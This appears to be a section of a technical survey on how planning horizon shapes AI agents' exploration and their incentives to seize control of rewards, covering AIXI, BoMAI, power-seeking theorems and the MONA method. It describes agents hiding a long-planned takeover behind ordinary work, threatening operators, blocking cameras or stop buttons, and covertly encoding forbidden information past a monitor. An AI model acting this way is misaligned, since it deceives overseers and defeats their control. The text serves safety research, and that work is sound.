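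This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's first impossibility result, because Inq's policy is random and their result concerns deterministic policies. In their example, a deterministic agent eventually has to stop going down six times in a row. A random agent could instead go down at each step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/6}$, independently of its other choices. The chance of six in a row is then about $1/t$. These chances add up to infinity, so such runs keep happening forever. But the agent's expected loss at step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because even after five downs it is unlikely to go down again.

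Inq also decides afresh at every step. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, which happens with probability at most 1 in 46,656. This is slow, but Cohen and colleagues point out that if the agent had to finish every long expedition it started, its value would drop sharply infinitely often, as it does with Thompson sampling.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Inq in simulated grids where one cell gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents used $\gamma = 0.99$ but planned only six steps ahead. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which tended to act randomly when it sampled an environment with the reward more than six steps away. These results support directed exploration as a practical method, but 50 short simulations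 can't test a claim about long-run optimality.

Strong optimality is also compatible with disaster. AIXI may never jump off a cliff that it believes to be fatal. A strongly optimal agent has to try eventually, because jumping leads to lasting reward in some computable environment, and the agent can't rule that environment out any other way. The agent still counts as strongly optimal if the jump kills it.

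### Two demands on the horizon

A long horizon makes exploration worth its cost, but it also requires the agent to know more about the distant future. The main results for three kinds of weights are:

| Discounting | Growth of the horizon | Bayesian agent in ergodic processes | Weakly optimal deterministic agent in all computable environments | Strongly optimal random agent in all computable environments |
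|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | None | May settle on the worse option | Exists | Exists |
| $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | In proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ | Self-optimising | Exists | Open |
| Power | In proportion to $t$ | Self-optimising | Impossible | Open |

Power weights do well in ergodic processes because what the agent learns in a fixed number of steps stays useful for the rest of its life. But a general computable environment can keep changing, and the agent may have to explore for a whole horizon to detect each change. The intermediate weights do well by both established standards, since their horizon grows without limit but takes up a shrinking share of the agent's life. This makes them a serious alternative to the quadratic weights that Hutter recommends, at least for an agent that has to learn.

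Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon, even one that grows slowly, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof. They prove that Inq's predictions about the next $m$ steps become accurate for any fixed $m$, but this doesn't imply accuracy over a window that keeps growing. Under quadratic discounting, for example, the window that covers 99% of the remaining discount weight is always 99 times the agent's age.

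## Horizon length and instrumental incentives

A long horizon gives an agent a reason to explore, because it has time to use what it learns. It gives the agent a similar reason to seek control over its surroundings. If control raises later reward, the agent has an instrumental incentive to gain it, even if the designer does not reward control itself. This incentive grows with the weight the agent gives to that later reward.

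### The price of control

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.9 per step by doing its job. At any time it can instead spend 10 steps gaining control of its rewards, earning nothing during those steps, and then earn 1 per step forever. It knows all this, so it has nothing to learn.

With $H$ undiscounted steps left, working gives $0.9H$ and investing in control gives $H - 10$, so the agent invests if $H > 100$. Under geometric discounting, the normalised value is 0.9 for working and $\gamma^{10}$ for investing, so the agent invests if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9895, an effective horizon of about 66 steps.

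The agent also has to decide when to start. Putting off the start from step $s$ to step $s+1$ gains 0.9 at step $s$ and loses 1 at step $s+10$, so delay pays as long as

$$\gamma_{s+10} < 0.9\,\gamma_s$$

Under geometric discounting, the ratio of these two weights is $\gamma^{10}$ at every age, so the agent either starts at once or never starts. With the quadratic weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the ratio rises with age, and from step 185 the agent no longer gains by delaying.

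At step $k$, a quadratic discounter values investing immediately at $k/(k+10)$, which exceeds the 0.9 value of never investing once $k$ is above 90. From step 91 to step 184, it prefers investing immediately to never investing, but it prefers waiting to both. At step 100, never investing is worth 0.900, investing immediately is worth 0.909, and waiting until step 185 is worth 0.926.

| Discounting | What the agent does |
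|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime $m$ | Invests at step 1 if $m > 100$, otherwise never |
| Moving horizon $H$ | Invests at step 1 if $H > 100$, otherwise never |
| Geometric | Invests at step 1 if $\gamma > 0.9895$, otherwise never |
| Quadratic | Works for 184 steps and invests at step 185 |
| Hyperbolic with $\kappa = 1$, naive | Always plans to invest about 90 steps later, and never does |

(A steady income has infinite value under hyperbolic weights, so the last row compares plans by the difference between them.)

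The quadratic discounter has planned since step 1 to switch from work to investment at step 185. The switch involves no new information or change of preferences. By the weights of step 1, the plan is worth only 0.00026 more than working forever. An operator who watched the agent for the first 184 steps would see only ordinary work. A growing horizon can make a harmless agent start to seek control as it ages, and time consistency ensures it carries out the plan.

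A quadratic discounter starts longer projects later, at an age of about 18.5 times the project's length if the job's reward is 0.9. A 1,000-step test would therefore reveal only projects of up to about 54 steps. A geometric discounter with $\gamma = 0.98$ would never begin even the 10-step project, but a quadratic discounter that lives long enough would begin any project of this kind, however long.

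The attempt may also fail. Suppose failure kills the agent, an outcome AIXI values at 0, and success has probability $p$. With $p = 0.95$, an undiscounted agent needs more than 190 remaining steps before it will try. With $p$ at 0.9 or below, no horizon is long enough, because success would bring too little extra reward to justify the risk.

A risk of shutdown is less protective than a discount factor, because control may remove the risk. Suppose the designer sets $\gamma = 0.999$ and the owner has a 2% chance of switching the agent off after each step. If control leaves this risk in place, each step has about 0.979 times the weight of the one before, and working has a higher discounted total than investing. If control removes the risk, the discounted total is about 43 for working and 809 for investing. Most of that gain comes from survival, since the total for investing would still be 728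 if the agent's income stayed at 0.9.

### Intervening in the reward

The model assumes that taking control leads to more reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that AIXI would come to believe this. Its mixture contains every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy lets AIXI take over the world and get the highest reward for the rest of its lifetime, AIXI will find that policy and follow it.

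The length of that lifetime therefore matters. AIXI might also do its job forever while wrongly believing that a takeover would fail, since it is not guaranteed to learn the results of actions it never takes. This gap in the argument is not reassuring, because nothing makes AIXI more likely to underestimate a takeover's chances than to overestimate them.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more general argument. Suppose designers send a large reward whenever the world is in a state they like. The agent may conclude that its goal is either that state of the world or the sending of the reward. Both hypotheses fit everything it sees while the reward system works normally. If it tampers with the system and receives a high reward, only the second still fits. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, so the agent has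 a reason to intervene in its own reward.

The conclusion assumes, among other things, that an advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win, which means that $p$ is high in the investment model. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as one of five possible remedies and raise concerns about all five. A short enough horizon removes the incentive in the investment model only because the project takes 10 steps. An agent that could gain control in one step would do so with any undiscounted horizon above 10.

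### Episodes in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design that doesn't depend on the length of the project. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), acts in episodes of $m$ steps and maximises only the undiscounted reward of the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types replies and rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

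BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then BoMAI has received every reward it is maximizing, so no outside project can increase those rewards, however long the episode lasts. With a moving horizon of $m$ steps, outside projects could increase the rewards the agent maximizes, because just before the operator left, the agent would still count rewards from the next $m - 1$ steps.

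BoMAI relies on a human mentor to explore its environment. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, with a probability that depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy.

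BoMAI could become ambitious even if its model has predicted everything correctly so far. The computer stores an episode's rewards in memory, which someone could alter later. If BoMAI believes that its reward is whatever the memory finally contains, rather than what the operator typed, it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the memory. A model based on the final memory contents makes the same predictions as one based on what the operator typed if no one has ever tampered with the memory.

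Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. Each world-model is a program with limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number $\beta$ below 1 for each extra cell of memory it has during an episode. A model in which the outside world keeps changing during the episode should need more cells than one in which the outside world stays fixed until the door opens. They assume that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one, and prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models then approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

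The evidence for this assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest network among the agents that scored above the median. That network's widest layer had 8 to 24 units on the three tasks with the fewest state variables, and 400 and 1,600 on the two with the most. This suggests that larger environments need larger models. But they didn't test whether modelling a room together with its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone, and they present the evidence only as preliminary.

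They also discuss several objections to the design:

- BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that operators can find and fix, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer.
- It could threaten the operator with harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that it would need the operator's help to carry out the threat, so an operator who left and did nothing would defeat it.
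- The theorem says nothing about how long BoMAI takes to become harmless. They expect it to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they have no proof.

The reply about threats is the weakest of these, because it depends on the operator recognising manipulation while alone with a very capable agent. BoMAI is also indifferent to the outside world, so it has no reason to avoid harm there and would give the most convincing answer even if that answer were dangerous to use.

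### Discount rates and keeping options open

The investment model has a single reward scheme. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask instead for how many reward functions an optimal agent would keep its options open. They define the power of a state $s$ as the average of the best value the agent could get from there, over a range of reward functions $R$:

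$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbf{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect.

Suppose each state has an independent reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets one random reward forever. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. If it can visit the second state only on alternate steps, its power is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$. This is also 2/3 at $\gamma = 0$, where only the next step counts, but it falls to 0.58 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

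A small example shows how the discount rate affects the choice between shutdown and survival. An agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a corridor and then settle in any one of nine rooms. Its rewards are random as before. The corridor gives 0.5 on average and the best of nine rooms gives 0.9, so the average value of survival is $0.5(1-\gamma) + 0.9\gamma$. Because the shutdown reward is uniform, the chance that it beats a given value $v$ is $1 - v$. The probability that shutdown is optimal is therefore

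$$1 - 0.5(1-\gamma) - 0.9\gamma = 0.5 - 0.4\gamma$$

It falls from 50% for a greedy agent to 10% for a very patient one.

Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind without assuming independent rewards. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. An action "tends" to be optimal if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under some further conditions the first action tends to be optimal at every discount rate. Few environments are symmetrical enough for this, but much weaker conditions suffice for agents that maximise average reward ($\gamma = 1$). Such agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state they can never leave. For $\gamma$ close to 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to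 accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Seeking power can also mean different things at different discount rates. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that at $\gamma = 0$, with independent rewards and predictable moves, the move that gains the most power leads to the state with the most immediate successors. At $\gamma = 1$, staying put gains as much power as any move, because later rewards are not discounted and the agent can still go anywhere later.

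These theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, so they don't apply directly to AIXI, whose states never recur. They also count all reassignments of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose reward functions with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

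### Influence that pays immediately

Shortening an agent's horizon might weaken any incentive for control that a long horizon creates. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this remedy in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for systems that can change what their users want, and find that horizon length affects influence in three separate ways.

A short horizon can prevent some kinds of influence. An agent trained over fewer than $N$ steps can't carry out a manipulation that takes $N$ steps, so it can't learn to do so through training.

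A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence a user, as in the investment model. In one example, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. The first exposure gives a reward of $-100$ because Bob dislikes it, but he then comes to enjoy the material, and each further exposure gives 100. Influencing him increases total reward only if the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for environments where the user can change only once and irreversibly. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough.

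The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can leave out the later harm of influence. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later. A system with a horizon of one step always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

If the investment model includes a trick of this sort, there may be no safe horizon. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 instead of 0.9 once, but doing so lowers all its later rewards to 0.89. The trick raises its total reward if $1 + 0.89(H-1) > 0.9H$, which means $H < 11$. An agent with a horizon between 12 and 99 steps then neither plays the trick nor seizes control. But if the trick lowers later rewards only to 0.899, it raises total reward for every horizon below 101 steps. Agents with $H \leq 100$ then play the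 trick, and agents with $H > 100$ seize control. A designer can't tell which case applies without knowing the environment.

### A planner with a short window

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an agent that acts indefinitely but always plans only $N$ steps ahead. Holtman expects three benefits. The agent never begins a project whose rewards all arrive more than $N$ steps later, which makes it easier to oversee. Mistakes in how the reward function treats the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And if the agent fought humans, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

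This planner has a moving horizon, so it can procrastinate as on the staircase. The horizon also limits long projects less than it seems to, because a long project may consist of small steps that each pay off quickly. Suppose the agent can give up 0.01 of reward at any step to raise all its later rewards by 0.001. With $N = 12$, it gives up 0.01 and gains $11 \cdot 0.001 = 0.011$ within its horizon, so it makes this trade at every step. After 100 steps its income has risen from 0.9 to 1, which is the income from full control in the original model. The agent gets there without ever planning more than 12 steps ahead, although it would have refused the single 10-step investment.

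Holtman treats short-sightedness as one of several safeguards. For agents with a long horizon, he proposes a rule that stops the agent when its expected total reward exceeds a set limit. With $\gamma = 0.999$ in the investment model, this total is 900 for working and 990 for investing, so a limit of 950 would stop the agent before it took its first step towards control. The agent plans in an imagined world without the rule, so it has no direct incentive to disable the rule. But Holtman warns that an agent can have indirect incentives to interfere with his other safeguards. For example, an agent that wanted to coerce people might first block access to its stop button to make its threats more effective.

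### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A designer who shortens the horizon usually gives up useful long-term planning as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep some of it by letting an overseer look ahead for the agent. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training maximises only the reward for the present action:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\right]$$

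Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In the investment model, the agent would take the first step towards control only if that step received at least 0.9 more approval than an ordinary step of work. An overseer who saw no merit in the project would not give that much approval, however much reward the project eventually produced.

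The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives an incentive to control all of them. The agent can still benefit from misleading the overseer about its present action.

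The method was tested in three environments. Two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step episodes, and the third was a small grid world.

| Environment | Multi-step hack learned by ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very simple tests that poor code can pass | Lower measured reward, but better code on separate tests |
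| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hiding the nationality in the wording of the summary | Decisions don't depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera with a box, then scoring with both | One box, no blocking |

In the loan task, the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary agent scored higher than cash flow alone would allow, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, which confirms that it was using nationality. The MONA agent's performance did not change.

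The grid world gives the most direct evidence about horizons. Each box in the hole gives a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent with a long enough horizon gains by taking up to 99 extra steps to score a second time. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon and found that agents with short horizons pushed in one box, while those with longer ones learned to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

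How the overseer forms the approval matters as much as the horizon. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. Training was still myopic, but the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy detected it. This happened because the reward for writing the summary depended on the later decision. The overseer should therefore judge whether an action looks like a good idea, without observing how it turns out.

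The same restriction limits what the agent can achieve, since it won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

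Two-step episodes are also weak evidence about projects that take hundreds of steps, and the method does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for instance, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A one-step horizon therefore limits an agent only if no single step can do much harm, and more capable agents need shorter steps.
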